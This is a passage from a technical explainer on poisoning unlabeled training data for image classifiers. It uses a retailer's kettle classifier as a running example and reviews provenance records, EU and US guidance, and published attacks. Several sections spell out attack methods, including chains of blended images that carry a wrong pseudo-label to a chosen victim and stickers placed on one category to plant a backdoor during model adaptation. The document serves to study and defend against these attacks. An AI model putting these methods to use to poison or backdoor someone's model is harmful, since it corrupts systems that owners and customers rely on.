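| Someone puts it on the real kettle | No | No | No | No |
| The contractor edits the file before signing | No | No | No | If the original record survives |
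| An outsider alters the file on its way to the retailer | No | Yes | No | If the original record survives |
| An employee replaces the file in storage | Yes, with hashes kept elsewhere | Yes | Yes, if someone checks the files and logged changes | If the original record survives |

### A signed dataset can still be poisoned

A dishonest contractor can sign all 500 of its stickered kettle photos, which is the main objection to this record-keeping. A signature could even make things worse if staff see the word "verified" and skip inspecting the photos.

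Defenders of provenance records reply that a supplier who has to sign its work will be more careful, and that good records let the owner undo the damage. The second argument is stronger. Suppose the retailer learns after six months that one subcontractor, who took 4,000 of the photos, added the stickers. Deleting those photos isn't enough, because the adapted model has already been trained on them. With a record for each photo, the retailer can remove the 4,000 and adapt the source model again on the other 96,000. If it knows only that the photos came from "the contractor", it has to drop all 60,000 that the contractor supplied. The retailer must also have recorded which version of the dataset it used for each model. NIST describes poison forensics, a technique that traces an attack on a deployed model back to the training samples that caused it. Records of origin could then connect those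 samples to a supplier.

Deterrence is less certain. It works only if someone eventually notices the attack, and a backdoor that leaves clean accuracy unchanged could go unnoticed for a long time. The signature may also implicate the wrong party. If an outsider poisons the photos on the contractor's server before the contractor signs the delivery, the poisoned photos carry the contractor's signature. A customer has little to fear from being linked to a throwaway account. The contractor, which is the supplier that worries the retailer most, has a reputation and other clients to lose, so the retailer can expect signatures to deter it somewhat.

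### What to require from a supplier

It is much easier to get these records by asking for them before signing a contract. The retailer should ask for:

- the origin of each photo, meaning the photographer and place, or the web address
- the date and method of collection, which might reveal that 500 kettle photos came from one phone on one afternoon
- every processing step, with software versions and settings, so that the retailer can repeat it
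- the name of each subcontractor and a list of the photos it handled
- the original files, which the supplier keeps for an agreed period after delivery
- the right to inspect originals and records, including those that subcontractors hold.

The originals are useful even if the retailer inspects only a few. If the contractor edited 500 of its 60,000 photos, a random sample of 360 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them:

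$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{500}{60{,}000}\right)^{360} \approx 0.95$$

After delivery, the retailer should choose a sample of the originals, repeat the documented processing on them, and compare the results with the delivered files. This works only if the contractor hands over genuine originals. A careful attacker would edit the originals too, although content credentials from the camera would make that harder.

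The NSA guidance also advises buyers to consider requiring a formal certificate that a supplier's data is free from known compromised data. Such a certificate is useful in a dispute, but it covers only known compromised data, so a supplier who never checked can sign it truthfully.

### Missing metadata

The agencies treat missing metadata as a security risk and recommend checking that metadata is complete and consistent before training. They also suggest filling gaps from reference data or trusted third parties. This can be useful, but it can also lead later readers to mistake a guess for a fact, as when someone fills in a missing collection date with the upload date. It is safer to enter "unknown" and store the estimate in a separate field, with a note on how it was made.

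A blank field is weak evidence of an attack, because many websites remove camera details when someone uploads a picture. The retailer can return photos with missing details to the contractor, whose contract required them. It can keep web photos of unknown origin in a separate group, so that they are easy to leave out of a comparison run. It should also check whether the gaps are concentrated in particular groups of photos. If 3% of the contractor's photos have no date, but 40% of those the source model classifies as kettles have none, the retailer should ask why. Complete metadata doesn't prove that a photo is authentic, since anyone can edit the date in an ordinary image file.

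Public datasets often lack even basic records, such as checksums, which are missing from the three newer web datasets that Carlini and colleagues mention. Published hashes for each version of a dataset could have helped the scam-text reviewers explain the impossible registration dates. Outsiders have more trouble checking records of subcontractors and processing steps than checksums and dates, so a buyer shouldn't assume that those records are any better.

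### Official guidance and legal duties

CISA published the joint guidance on May 22, 2025, and in *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages federal agencies, defense companies and operators of critical infrastructure to review it. The guidance recommends signatures for data used in fine-tuning and any other later process that changes a model's parameters, and new validation whenever new data or user feedback enters the model. These recommendations aren't limited to labeled data, so they cover both model adaptation and continued pretraining. They are harder to apply to test-time adaptation, where a model may learn from an input seconds after it arrives. The agencies also advise organizations that lack the resources to vet web-crawled data not to use it until better trust infrastructure exists.

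NIST's taxonomy, which is voluntary guidance, explicitly covers unlabeled data, including attacks on semi-supervised learning in which the attacker poisons a small part of the unlabeled set. It also describes real attacks on a chatbot, a spam filter and a malware service, all of which kept learning after release. In its brief advice on records, NIST recommends provenance and integrity checks in general terms and published hashes for web downloads, but does not specify what a supplier should record.

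The relevant duties that the EU AI Act imposes on high-risk systems don't apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union postponed them from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as biometrics, and to August 2, 2028 for AI that falls under certain EU product laws. A system already on the market by its deadline stays exempt unless its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case.

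Once Article 10 of the European Commission's consolidated text applies, it will require developers to manage how they collect data, where it comes from and how they prepare it. It doesn't require hashes, signatures or a record for each item. Article 15 requires measures against data poisoning "where appropriate", which gives developers a lot of discretion.

Unlabeled data seems to count as training data under the Commission's text, because Article 3 defines training data as data used to fit a system's learnable parameters and doesn't mention labels. The photos that a retailer feeds to SHOT would therefore qualify. Data used to recompute batch-normalization means and deviations is a less clear case, because those numbers are arguably not learnable parameters. Article 10 also refers to data sets used to develop a system, which is an awkward description of live inputs. Article 15's rule for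 systems that continue to learn concerns biased outputs that influence later inputs, not inputs that an attacker has planted.

Adaptation after release may also require a new conformity assessment, the formal check that a high-risk system meets the rules. According to the Commission's *Recital 128*, a change that may affect compliance should trigger a new assessment, but automatic learning should not if the developer planned and assessed it in advance. A developer could therefore get approval for test-time adaptation before anyone knows what data the model will learn from.

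The Act will also require written agreements between developers of high-risk systems and companies that supply them with models, tools, services, components or processes. Datasets aren't on that list, and it isn't clear whether collecting photos counts as a service. The retailer's product classifier is probably not high-risk anyway, so the retailer will have to write these requirements into its own contract.

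## How unlabeled samples come to teach wrong answers

The usual way to teach a classifier something false is to mislabel an example, such as by labeling a photo of a heater "kettle". The retailer's contractor can't do this, because its photos have no labels. But unlabeled photos can still teach the classifier wrong answers, not just waste training time.

During adaptation, the photo gets a pseudo-label, which can depend on the other photos in the set. Someone who chooses the photos can therefore influence the labels without writing any. There is a theoretical reason why the owner may not notice when the pseudo-labels are wrong, and experiments on semi-supervised learning show that an attacker can make them wrong on purpose.

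### A lower bound on target error

The theory comes from *Understanding the Limits of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Data Poisoning* (Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues, 2021), which considers a task with two categories and an owner who still has labeled source data. A network turns each input into features $z$, and a classifier $h$ turns the features into the probability of the first category. Many methods for this setting train the network to classify the source data correctly while making the source and target features look alike as a whole.

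The bound uses these terms:

- $e_S(h)$ is the source error, the average gap between the classifier's output and the true answer on source data.
- $e_T(h)$ is the target error, the same average on target data.
- $f_S(z)$ is the probability that a source input with features $z$ truly belongs to the first category, and $f_T(z)$ is the same for a target input.
- $e_S(f_S, f_T)$ is the average gap between those two functions over the source features, and $e_T(f_S, f_T)$ is the average over the target features. Both measure labeling mismatch, meaning how far the same features stand for different categories in the two domains.
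- $D_1(p_S, p_T) = \int |p_S(z) - p_T(z)|\,dz$ is the distribution mismatch. It is 0 if source and target features have the same distribution and 2 if they don't overlap at all.

For every network and classifier,

$$e_T(h) \;\ge\; \max\{e_S(f_S, f_T),\, e_T(f_S, f_T)\} - e_S(h) - D_1(p_S, p_T)$$

The target error is at least the labeling mismatch minus both the source error and the distribution mismatch. If the labeling mismatch is 0.30, the source error 0.02 and the distribution mismatch 0.08, the target error can't be below 0.20.

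The proof is short. At any point $z$, the gap between $f_S$ and $f_T$ is at most the gap between $f_S$ and $h$ plus the gap between $h$ and $f_T$. Averaged over the target features, the second gap is the target error. The first gap would be the source error if the average ran over source features. Switching to target features can raise it by at most $D_1$, because no gap is larger than 1. So

$$e_T(f_S, f_T) \le e_S(h) + D_1(p_S, p_T) + e_T(h)$$

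and rearranging gives half of the bound. The same argument over the source features gives the other half.

Training pushes the source error and the distribution mismatch toward 0, and the owner can estimate both. When both are 0, the bound and an older upper bound together imply that the target error equals the labeling mismatch. Nobody can compute the labeling mismatch without target labels, so the owner can measure 0 for both quantities and still not know the target error.

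### Three arrangements of clusters

Mehra and colleagues illustrate this with points on a plane. Each domain has two round clusters of points, and the network can keep only one number per point, its position along a line that the network learns.

In the first case, adaptation succeeds. The source clusters lie at (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the target clusters lie at (1, 1) and (1, −1). In both domains, points in the upper half belong to the first category. The network learns to keep only each point's height, which has the same distribution in both domains. Source error, distribution mismatch and target error are all 0.

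The second case has the same unlabeled data as the first, so training produces the same model. But in the target domain, the first category is now the lower half. Source error and distribution mismatch are both 0, and the labeling mismatch is now 1. The bound gives $e_T(h) \ge 1 - 0 - 0 = 1$, so the model gets every target point wrong.

The third case could go either way. The source clusters lie above and below the center, at (0, 1) and (0, −1), with the first category on top. The target clusters lie to the left and right, at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), with the first category on the left. To make the domains overlap, the network has to tilt its line by about 45 degrees, and both directions of tilt fit the data equally well. One puts the left target cluster at 0.70 on the line, next to the first source category at 0.72. The other puts it at −0.70, next to the wrong category. From random starting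 points, training ended in each solution about half the time. The target error was below 0.001 with the right tilt and about 0.33 with the wrong one. (The error here is a squared difference between probabilities, so 0.33 isn't the share of misclassified points.)

In the third case, a few unlabeled points could decide which tilt training favors. Suppose an attacker adds two small groups of target points, spread as widely as the original clusters, around (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5). The wrong tilt puts them at about 0.71 and −0.71, on top of the source clusters, while the right tilt puts them near 0, between those clusters. The wrong tilt now matches the source data better, so training favors it. Mehra and colleagues didn't test this attack, but it follows from their setup.

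Their experiments gave the attacker more power, allowing poisoned images with labels of the attacker's choice to be added to the labeled source data. In most tests, the number of poisoned images equaled 10% of the target data. One test adapted a model between two handwritten-digit collections, MNIST and USPS, using DANN, a method that trains the network until a second network can't distinguish source features from target features. Accuracy on the target digits was 92.2% without poison. Adding target digits, each labeled as the next digit up, reduced it to 1.0%. Adding source digits with the same wrong labels did no harm, with accuracy at 93.4%, because the many correct source labels outweighed them.

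Another method, CDAN, also uses the model's predicted categories for the target data when it aligns the two domains. On the same task, its accuracy was still 90.2% with 4% poison, but fell to 42.9% with 6% and 1.9% with 10%. Mehra and colleagues explain that correct predictions at first reinforce the correct alignment, but once enough predictions are wrong, they reinforce the wrong one.

Model adaptation uses no source data, so these accuracy figures show only how much damage a wrong alignment does. Only the bound and the three cases are relevant to whether someone can cause a wrong alignment with unlabeled target data alone.

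### A chain of photos from a kettle to a heater

*Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (Carlini, 2021) introduced the first attack to poison only the unlabeled data in semi-supervised learning. In this setting, the owner has a few labeled examples, and the leading methods at the time gave the other images pseudo-labels. One method, UDA, treated an image as labeled once the model was at least 95% confident. The methods also trained the model to give slightly altered copies of an image the same label.

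A label therefore tends to spread from an image to others that resemble it. Normally this is how a method can learn a whole category from a handful of labeled examples. The attacker uses the same process to carry a label into the wrong category:

1. Choose a victim, an image that the trained model should later misclassify, and the wrong category it should get.
2. Find a starting image that truly belongs to that category and that the model will classify correctly, ideally one of the owner's labeled examples.
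3. Blend the two pixel by pixel, $x_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,x_{\text{start}} + \alpha\,x_{\text{victim}}$, for many values of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.
4. Add all the blends to the unlabeled data, including the two end points.

A simplified example, with each photo represented by one number, shows how the label spreads. The owner has a labeled kettle at 0 and a labeled heater at 8, and the victim is a heater at 5. The model puts every photo in the category of the nearest labeled photo, but assigns a pseudo-label only if that labeled photo is no more than 1 away. Pseudo-labeled photos count as labeled from the next round on. The attacker adds six unlabeled photos at 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the one at 5 is a copy of the victim.

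| Round | Photos that get the pseudo-label "kettle" | Boundary between kettles and heaters | Category of the victim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | None | 4.0 | Heater |
| 1 | 0 and 1 | 4.5 | Heater |
| 2 | 2 | 5.0 | Tie |
| 3 | 3 | 5.5 | Kettle |
| 4 | 4 | 6.0 | Kettle |
| 5 | 5 (the victim's copy) | 6.5 | Kettle |

Each pseudo-label looks reasonable when the model assigns it, because a very similar photo already has the same one. If the attacker had added only the victim's copy, that copy would never have received a pseudo-label, because the nearest labeled photo is 3 away. If the photo at 2 were missing, the label would stop at 1 and the model would still classify the victim as a heater. Honest data can also protect the victim. With two genuine heater photos at 6 and 7, the label "heater" would reach the victim's copy in round 3, before the chain's label did.

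The chain behaved in much the same way in a real training run. At first the model gave every poisoned image a 10% chance of belonging to each of the ten categories. After ten passes through the data it classified the starting image correctly, and then it began giving the blends the same label, one after another. It gave the victim that label at around the 80th pass.

A confidence threshold doesn't stop this, because the model is confident about each link by the time it trains on it. *C-Score* (2026), a study of semi-supervised learning with contaminated data, describes the general problem. When unlabeled data stop resembling the labeled data, confidence may no longer indicate whether a pseudo-label is any good, and training on such labels can systematically mislead the model.

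### How often it worked

Carlini tested the attack on three methods (MixMatch, UDA and FixMatch) and three image collections, choosing the victims and wrong categories at random. The table gives the number of successes in 8 trials.

| Collection and method | 0.1% poisoned | 0.2% poisoned | 0.5% poisoned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects), MixMatch | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10, UDA | 5 | 7 | 8 |
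| CIFAR-10, FixMatch | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| SVHN (house numbers), MixMatch | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| SVHN, UDA | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| SVHN, FixMatch | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| STL-10 (larger photos), MixMatch | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| STL-10, FixMatch | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| All settings | 67% | 81% | 91% |

The models' ordinary accuracy didn't suffer. A count out of 8 is a rough measure, since seven successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 47% to almost 100%. The rows of the table also reuse the same randomly selected images, so the overall percentages are based on fewer target images than trials. There were so few trials because a single FixMatch run took 20 hours on a graphics processor for CIFAR-10 and more than five days for STL-10.

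In the retailer's set of 100,000 photos, 0.1% is 100 photos, far fewer than the 500 stickered kettles in the earlier example. A customer with a few accounts could upload 100 photos. But the attack changes the answer for only one chosen image. A contractor who wants every heater of some model to pass as a kettle would need a chain for each photo, so a trigger that works on any photo would probably suit the contractor better.

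Simple blends also look like double exposures, which a person would find odd. To avoid this, Carlini used an image generator to produce intermediate pictures in which one object gradually turned into another. The attack succeeded in 9 of 10 trials with 1% of the data poisoned.

### What the attacker needs to know

The basic attack assumes that the attacker knows at least one of the owner's labeled examples. For an attacker who doesn't, Carlini first tried starting the chain of blended images at an arbitrary image of the intended category. The starting image and the victim image did end up with the same label, but it was usually neither the intended label nor the victim's correct one, because a blend in the middle happened to pass the confidence threshold first and its label spread in both directions. Adding chains from other images of the intended category to the starting image made the intended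 label more likely. With 1% poison, the attack then gave the victim a wrong label in every trial and the intended label in half of them. Any wrong label would be enough for an attacker who only wants the victim misclassified.

The variant closest to model adaptation begins with a trained model whose weights the attacker knows. Carlini first trained a model on half of the unlabeled data and gave the attacker a copy. The attacker no longer needed a real image as the starting point. It searched for the smallest change to the victim that made this model give the wrong answer, and used the changed image as the start of the chain:

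$$x_{\text{start}} = x_{\text{victim}} + \delta, \quad \text{with the smallest } \|\delta\| \text{ for which the model gives the wrong category}$$

This makes the chain very short, so the label spreads quickly. The attacker poisoned 0.1% of the data, all of it in the second half, and training continued. The attack succeeded in 8 of 10 trials. Carlini describes it as more effective than the basic attack, but its clearer advantage is speed, since the basic attack did at least as well against FixMatch on CIFAR-10, succeeding in 7 of 8 trials.

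This setup still differs from model adaptation because correctly labeled examples stayed in the training data, the unlabeled images were of the same kind before and after the attack, and the attacker had the exact weights. The retailer's contractor doesn't have the weights, but an owner who adapts a publicly available model such as CLIP should assume that every supplier can download them.

It also isn't clear how well a chain would work against SHOT or NRC. NRC matches neighbors, which is close to the process the chain exploits. The survey *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) notes that neighbor-based labels can spread errors through unreliable neighbors. SHOT's category centers are averages, so 100 blended photos would probably move the center of 1,540 kettles only a little. Sheng and colleagues attacked model adaptation directly, but with triggers instead of chains.

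### What made the attack fail

The spacing of the blends strongly affects whether the attack succeeds. Carlini compared eleven ways of distributing them against FixMatch on CIFAR-10. The best distribution placed images three times as densely near the start as near the victim, and succeeded in 7 of 8 trials with 0.1% poison. A distribution with almost no images near the victim never succeeded at that rate, because the label spread only about nine-tenths of the way. Placing most images near the victim succeeded in 3 of 8 trials, because the label usually didn't spread beyond the starting image. With 0.5% poison, even the worst distributions succeeded in at least 6 of 8 trials, so spacing matters less when an attacker can add more images.

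Several attempts to improve the attack didn't help. Splitting the same number of images across several chains to one victim was always worse than using a single chain. Adding a little random noise to the blends made no difference, and adding more weakened the attack. Carlini also failed to calculate the best spacing directly, because the effect of any one image depended on which others were present. Letting the attacker add a correctly labeled example to the labeled data brought no benefit beyond that of a well-chosen starting image.

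Later studies confirmed that attacks on unlabeled data depend on the pseudo-labels the model assigns to the poisoned samples. *Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning* (Connor and Emanuele, 2022) describes an attack that blended images from the attacker's chosen category with images from other categories and added a trigger. The attack worked consistently when the other image made up 40% of the blend, but failed at 60%. The more heavily altered images received confident pseudo-labels from many different categories, so the model didn't learn to associate the trigger with any one category. An attacker who writes the labels doesn't have this problem, and in the labeled version of a similar attack, stronger alterations kept working better.

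The chain did not work for every purpose. In *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data*, Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr (2022) tried to plant a backdoor with chains that led from an ordinary image to the same image with a trigger. The model gave all the poisoned images the intended label, but the backdoor remained weak. The researchers suspect that the model learned little about the trigger from images in which it was faint.

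### Are more accurate methods easier to poison?

Carlini found that more accurate methods were easier to attack. With 0.2% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time against three recent methods. It rarely succeeded against four older ones, whose accuracy reached only about 60%. The recent methods also became less vulnerable when Carlini deliberately reduced their accuracy to between 70% and 80%. The proposed explanation is that a better method extracts more from unlabeled data, including whatever an attacker has put there. If so, poisoning would become more effective as methods become more accurate.

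Carlini adds two caveats. He developed the attack mostly on recent methods, so it may work better against them, though its simplicity makes this unlikely. The finding also applies to methods, not individual models. With more labeled examples, the same method produces a more accurate model that is often less vulnerable, because it relies less on guessed labels. When the number of labels in CIFAR-10 rose from 40 to 4,000, successful attacks on MixMatch fell from 5 of 8 to 1 of 8, while those on FixMatch stayed at 7 of 8.

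Some of the apparent protection from low accuracy may instead come from short training. The weakened versions had smaller networks and trained for fewer steps, and a label needs time to move along a chain link by link. In another of the experiments, a quarter of the usual training on half of the unlabeled data reduced the success rate to 51%.

Later evidence is mixed. Shejwalkar and colleagues used triggers to attack one category at a time. With a couple of exceptions, attacks were less successful on categories the model recognized less well, which makes sense because fewer of the poisoned images received the pseudo-label the attacker wanted. In the exceptions, the model recognized the category easily but the attack worked only about 65% of the time, perhaps because the category's real features were so simple that the model could recognize it without the trigger.

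The pattern is weaker across methods. On STL-10, MixMatch was 86.7% accurate on clean data before the attack, which succeeded 86.2% of the time. FlexMatch, a newer method, was slightly more accurate at 88.1%, but the attack succeeded only 49.8% of the time. The comparison isn't quite fair, as MixMatch had three times as many labels and faced a stronger trigger, but it does show that accuracy alone doesn't predict vulnerability. Choosing a less accurate adaptation method for safety on this evidence would be a mistake, because it would certainly reduce accuracy and might not protect the model.

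Later evidence supports the general vulnerability better than it supports this explanation. In *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) still measured an average success rate of 84.7% for trigger-based attacks on semi-supervised learning, which their defense reduced to 1.8%. Carlini had also proposed a defense against the chain attack, based on how predictions change during training.

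### Some victims are much easier than others

An average success rate can hide large differences between victims. Carlini trained 1,600 more models, one for each pairing of 40 starting images with 40 victims, using the shortened training with the 51% success rate. Attacks meant to make the model label the victim "bird" or "cat" succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 25% for "horse". Some victims almost never changed category, while others almost always did. Some starting images could poison nearly any victim. Carlini found no explanation, and no way to identify a good starting image except by trying it.

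Xu, Zhang and colleagues measured the variation more closely in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2026, first released in 2025). They attacked 100 airplane images from CIFAR-10, aiming for each of the nine wrong categories in turn and repeating every attack eight times. The average success rate was 78.9%, but 58.7% of the attacks succeeded every time and 17.4% succeeded less than 40% of the time. They slightly altered labeled images, left the correct labels in place, and knew the training data and the type of network. The experiment is therefore evidence about how much victims differ, but only indirect evidence about attacks on unlabeled data.

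Xu and colleagues also found a way to predict which images are easy to attack. They trained 100 models on clean data, recorded each model's prediction for every test image after each of 40 passes, and calculated how often the predictions for each image were correct. Attacks succeeded 47.3% of the time on airplanes that the models nearly always got right, and 93.8% of the time on those the models got right least often. This result compares images under one method, so it doesn't contradict Carlini's finding about accurate methods.

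The difference was larger when the attacker added less poison. For dog images, 1% poison worked almost every time on both groups. At 0.1%, it worked 26% of the time on the images that models classified most reliably and 66% of the time on those they classified least reliably.

A finished model's confidence could not replace this record. In one comparison, the model averaged more than 99.8% confidence in the correct category for both groups of airplanes, yet the attack succeeded 47% of the time on one group and 91% on the other. The method failed on TinyImageNet, a collection with 200 categories and only 500 training images in each, where the images with the worst record were sometimes the hardest to poison. It also needs the true labels, although a version that counts how often the most common prediction appears, whether or not it is correct, gave similar but weaker results.

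The model's average performance across all products matters less to the retailer than the risk of misclassifying the few recalled heaters. If the model's prediction for one of those heaters kept switching between "heater" and "kettle" during training, the retailer should have a person check that product, even if the finished model is 99% confident.

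## Backdoors planted by the supplier of a target dataset

If the retailer's contractor wants any heater with the sticker to pass as a kettle, and not just the heater in one chosen photo, the adapted model must learn to treat the sticker as a sign of a kettle. Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Trust the Unlabeled Target Data?*, carried out the first attack of this kind on model adaptation. Sheng and colleagues published a revised version in 2025 as *Protecting Model Adaptation from Trojans in the Unlabeled Data*, with much higher success rates.

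The attacker in these experiments supplies the target data, controlling the whole set in most cases and only the images of one category in the hardest case. The attacker never sees the source model's weights, can't influence the training, and doesn't know which adaptation method the owner will use. But the attacker knows either the true category of each image or the source model's prediction for it, which a public query service might reveal.

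The retailer's contractor fits this description fairly well. It took the photos, so it knows what they show. The main difference is that it supplies only about 60% of the kettle photos.

### How the sticker becomes a sign of a kettle

Because the contractor can't write labels, it puts the sticker only on real kettles. The source model recognizes most of these by their shape and gives them the correct pseudo-label. It is then trained to give that label with more confidence, and it can use any feature the photos share to do so, including the sticker.

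A simplified calculation shows how this affects heaters. Let the log-odds of "kettle" against "heater" be

$$z = a\,s + b\,t$$

where $s$ is the evidence from the object's shape and $t$ is 1 if the photo has a sticker and 0 otherwise. The new photos are less clear than the catalog pictures, so $s$ is only 0.4 for a kettle and −0.4 for a heater. The source model starts with $a = 2$ and ignores stickers, so $b = 0$. A stickered kettle then has log-odds of 0.8, or a 69% probability of being a kettle.

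Each training step on that photo raises both weights in proportion to their inputs, so $b$ grows 2.5 times as fast as $a$. When $b$ reaches 0.95, $a$ is 2.38. The model now assigns the stickered kettle an 87% probability of being a kettle, which looks like progress. For a stickered heater, the shape contributes −0.95 and the sticker +0.95, so the model assigns each category a probability of 50%. With a little more training, it will classify the stickered heater as a kettle.

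This calculation leaves out the ordinary photos, which weaken the attack because they raise the weight on shape but not the weight on the sticker. If the contractor also put stickers on heaters, those photos would get the pseudo-label "heater" and lower $b$. The attacker therefore needs the trigger to appear mostly in one category, and in a good share of that category's photos.

Checking labels doesn't reveal this attack, because every stickered kettle really is a kettle. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) concludes that defenses against attacks with correct labels have to detect anomalies in the model's features or its training behavior. Paying people to label the new data may not help either. *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (2025) describes a backdoor attack on active learning, in which people label the new samples for which the model's predictions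 are least certain. The attacker alters some samples before they enter the unlabeled pool, and people then label them correctly.

### Success rates on three image collections

Sheng and colleagues had reasons to expect that model adaptation would be hard to attack. A trained source model tends to ignore patterns irrelevant to its task. Adding a new feature to a category the model has finished learning is also difficult, and adaptation changes the model less than training from scratch does.

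The researchers attacked SHOT and NRC on Office (31 categories), Office-Home (65) and miniDomainNet (40), which contains clip art, paintings, real photos and sketches. In each task they used 80% of the target images for adaptation and kept 20% for testing. One trigger was a cartoon picture blended into the image. The other was a perturbation, a computed pattern that tends to push image classifiers toward the attacker's category. Both are larger than a small sticker because adaptation methods randomly crop and alter training images, which can remove a small trigger.

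The table gives averages over 12 tasks per collection, for an attacker who knows the true categories.

| Collection and method | Clean accuracy without poison | Clean accuracy, blended trigger | Attack success, blended trigger | Clean accuracy, perturbation | Attack success, perturbation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office-Home, SHOT | 70.4% | 70.2% | 80.8% | 70.7% | 75.8% |
| Office-Home, NRC | 69.6% | 69.4% | 86.9% | 69.4% | 48.6% |
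| miniDomainNet, SHOT | 79.8% | 78.8% | 45.2% | 78.5% | 77.5% |
| miniDomainNet, NRC | 80.7% | 80.4% | 50.3% | 80.2% | 51.4% |

On Office, the perturbation succeeded 81.6% of the time with SHOT and 57.6% with NRC.

The blended trigger lowered clean accuracy on Office-Home by only 0.2 points with either method. A retailer couldn't notice a change that small, especially since it doesn't know what accuracy an unpoisoned dataset would have produced.

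The attack also needed few images. An Office-Home style has about 3,900 images on average, of which about 3,100 go into adaptation. The attacked category makes up about 2.5% of those 3,100, or roughly 80 images, which is the most that an attacker who uses true categories can poison.

Success rates varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. With SHOT on miniDomainNet, the blended trigger succeeded 63.3% of the time when the source model came from clip art, but only 26.0% when it came from real photos. The retailer's case most resembles the Office-Home tasks that start from product shots. In those, the blended trigger succeeded 62.5% of the time with SHOT and 89.3% with NRC. These results aren't enough to recommend SHOT as the safer method, because the perturbation succeeded more often with SHOT (78.2%) than with NRC (51.8%).

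### Guessed labels, other networks and smaller doses

An attacker who doesn't know the true categories can use the source model's predictions. In the preprint, the attacker poisons the images that the model assigns to the chosen category, plus half as many again from those it ranks as next most likely to belong there. With the perturbation and SHOT on Office-Home, this method reached 90.7%, compared with 75.8% when the attacker used the true categories.

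One likely reason guessed labels worked better than true ones is that the attacker poisoned more images. Another is that pseudo-labels matter more than true categories during adaptation. A kettle that the source model misclassifies as a vase probably gets the pseudo-label "vase", so a trigger on it becomes associated with the wrong category. Choosing images by the model's own predictions avoids this. The advantage isn't reliable, though. In the preprint's weaker attack with the blended trigger, guessed labels averaged 27% against 23% for true ones over six tasks, but did worse on two of them.

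These guesses came from the source model, which the retailer doesn't make public. An outsider could instead try a public model such as CLIP, which is probably accurate enough to pick out most of the kettles, but Sheng and colleagues tested only the source model's predictions.

The type of network made a considerable difference. The following results are for the blended trigger with SHOT on Office-Home.

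| Network | Clean accuracy after poisoning | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-101 | 72.8% | 87.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 70.2% | 80.8% |
| ConvNext | 79.3% | 72.5% |
| MobileNet | 61.8% | 60.2% |
| VGG16 | 62.5% | 56.2% |
| ViT-Base | 70.7% | 48.4% |

The most accurate network, ConvNext, was in the middle, so these results show no simple trade-off between accuracy and safety. The figure for ViT-Base, the only pure transformer in the list, may be unreliable because the network's clean accuracy was 56.1% on tasks that start from clip art, compared with at least 73% on the others. Either the poison or a failed training run could have caused the low accuracy, and there is no unpoisoned run of the same network to compare it with.

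Sheng and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate with the blended trigger on Office-Home. Higher poisoning rates made the attack succeed more often, while clean accuracy stayed almost the same. An attacker who controls only part of a category should therefore expect a lower success rate than the 80.8% in the main results.

### How much of the success comes from the poison

A trigger can cause errors even in a model that nobody has poisoned. Researchers measuring a backdoor should therefore also test a model adapted on clean data, and record how often it gives the attacker's chosen answer on images with the trigger. The main tables in the published paper leave this rate blank for unpoisoned models.

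The omission matters most for the perturbation, which the attacker computes specifically to mislead classifiers. The preprint states that this pattern succeeds less often on the source model than on the model after the attack, because of the random alterations to training images, but it gives no number. A cartoon overlaid on a photo could also confuse a clean model, though it is less clear why the model's wrong answers would all be the attacker's category.

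Indirect evidence suggests that the poison causes most of the attack's success. For the blended trigger, success rose with the poisoning rate, which wouldn't happen if the trigger worked equally well on any model. For the perturbation, DiffAdapt, the paper's own defense, cut success with SHOT on Office-Home from 75.8% to 2.6% without changing the test images, although the random noise it adds during training might also make a model less sensitive to such patterns. Because a control is missing, the exact size of the poison's effect is uncertain, but the effect probably exists.

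The success rates also depend heavily on how the trigger is made. On the six Office-Home tasks that start from clip art or product shots, the blended trigger with SHOT averaged about 23% in the preprint and 76% in the published version. The preprint blended in the cartoon at 20% strength, but the later description of the experiments gives no strength. The most likely explanation for the higher figure is a trigger that a person could see more easily.

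Every experiment attacked the first category in alphabetical order, so the results provide little evidence of how much categories differ. All the experiments involved image classification, which Sheng and colleagues list as a limitation. They also expect backdoors to be harder to plant when a model adapts online, because online methods usually change the model only slightly.

### Semi-supervised learning needs the least poison

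Shejwalkar and colleagues had already shown that a similar attack works in semi-supervised learning. With 0.2% of the training data poisoned, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time for most combinations of method and dataset. On CIFAR-10, 0.2% is about 100 images, or 2% of the attacked category. CIFAR-100 has ten times as many categories, so the same number of images is 20% of the attacked category.

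Before designing this attack, the researchers tried five older ones, and all of them failed. One, DeHiB, had a success rate of 0% even with 20 times as much poisoned data. From these failures, they concluded that the poisoned images should really belong to the attacker's target category, so that the model gives them the intended pseudo-label without help. They also concluded that the trigger has to survive training methods that blank out part of an image or add heavy noise. They assumed an attacker who knew the categories but had none of the owner's data and didn't know the type of network.

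In Connor and Emanuele's experiments on the same kind of learning, the average attack success rate was as high as 96.9%. These methods train a network from scratch with very few labels, so the trigger doesn't have to override categories the model has already learned well. This is probably why attacks on them need less poisoned data than attacks on model adaptation, although no one has compared the two under equal conditions.

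### Self-supervised learning: backdoors without pseudo-labels

A model can learn a backdoor even from training that involves no categories. In self-supervised learning, the owner first trains a feature extractor on unlabeled images, then trains a small classifier on the extracted features with a few labeled images. Many methods train the extractor to produce the same features for two randomly cropped and recolored copies of each image.

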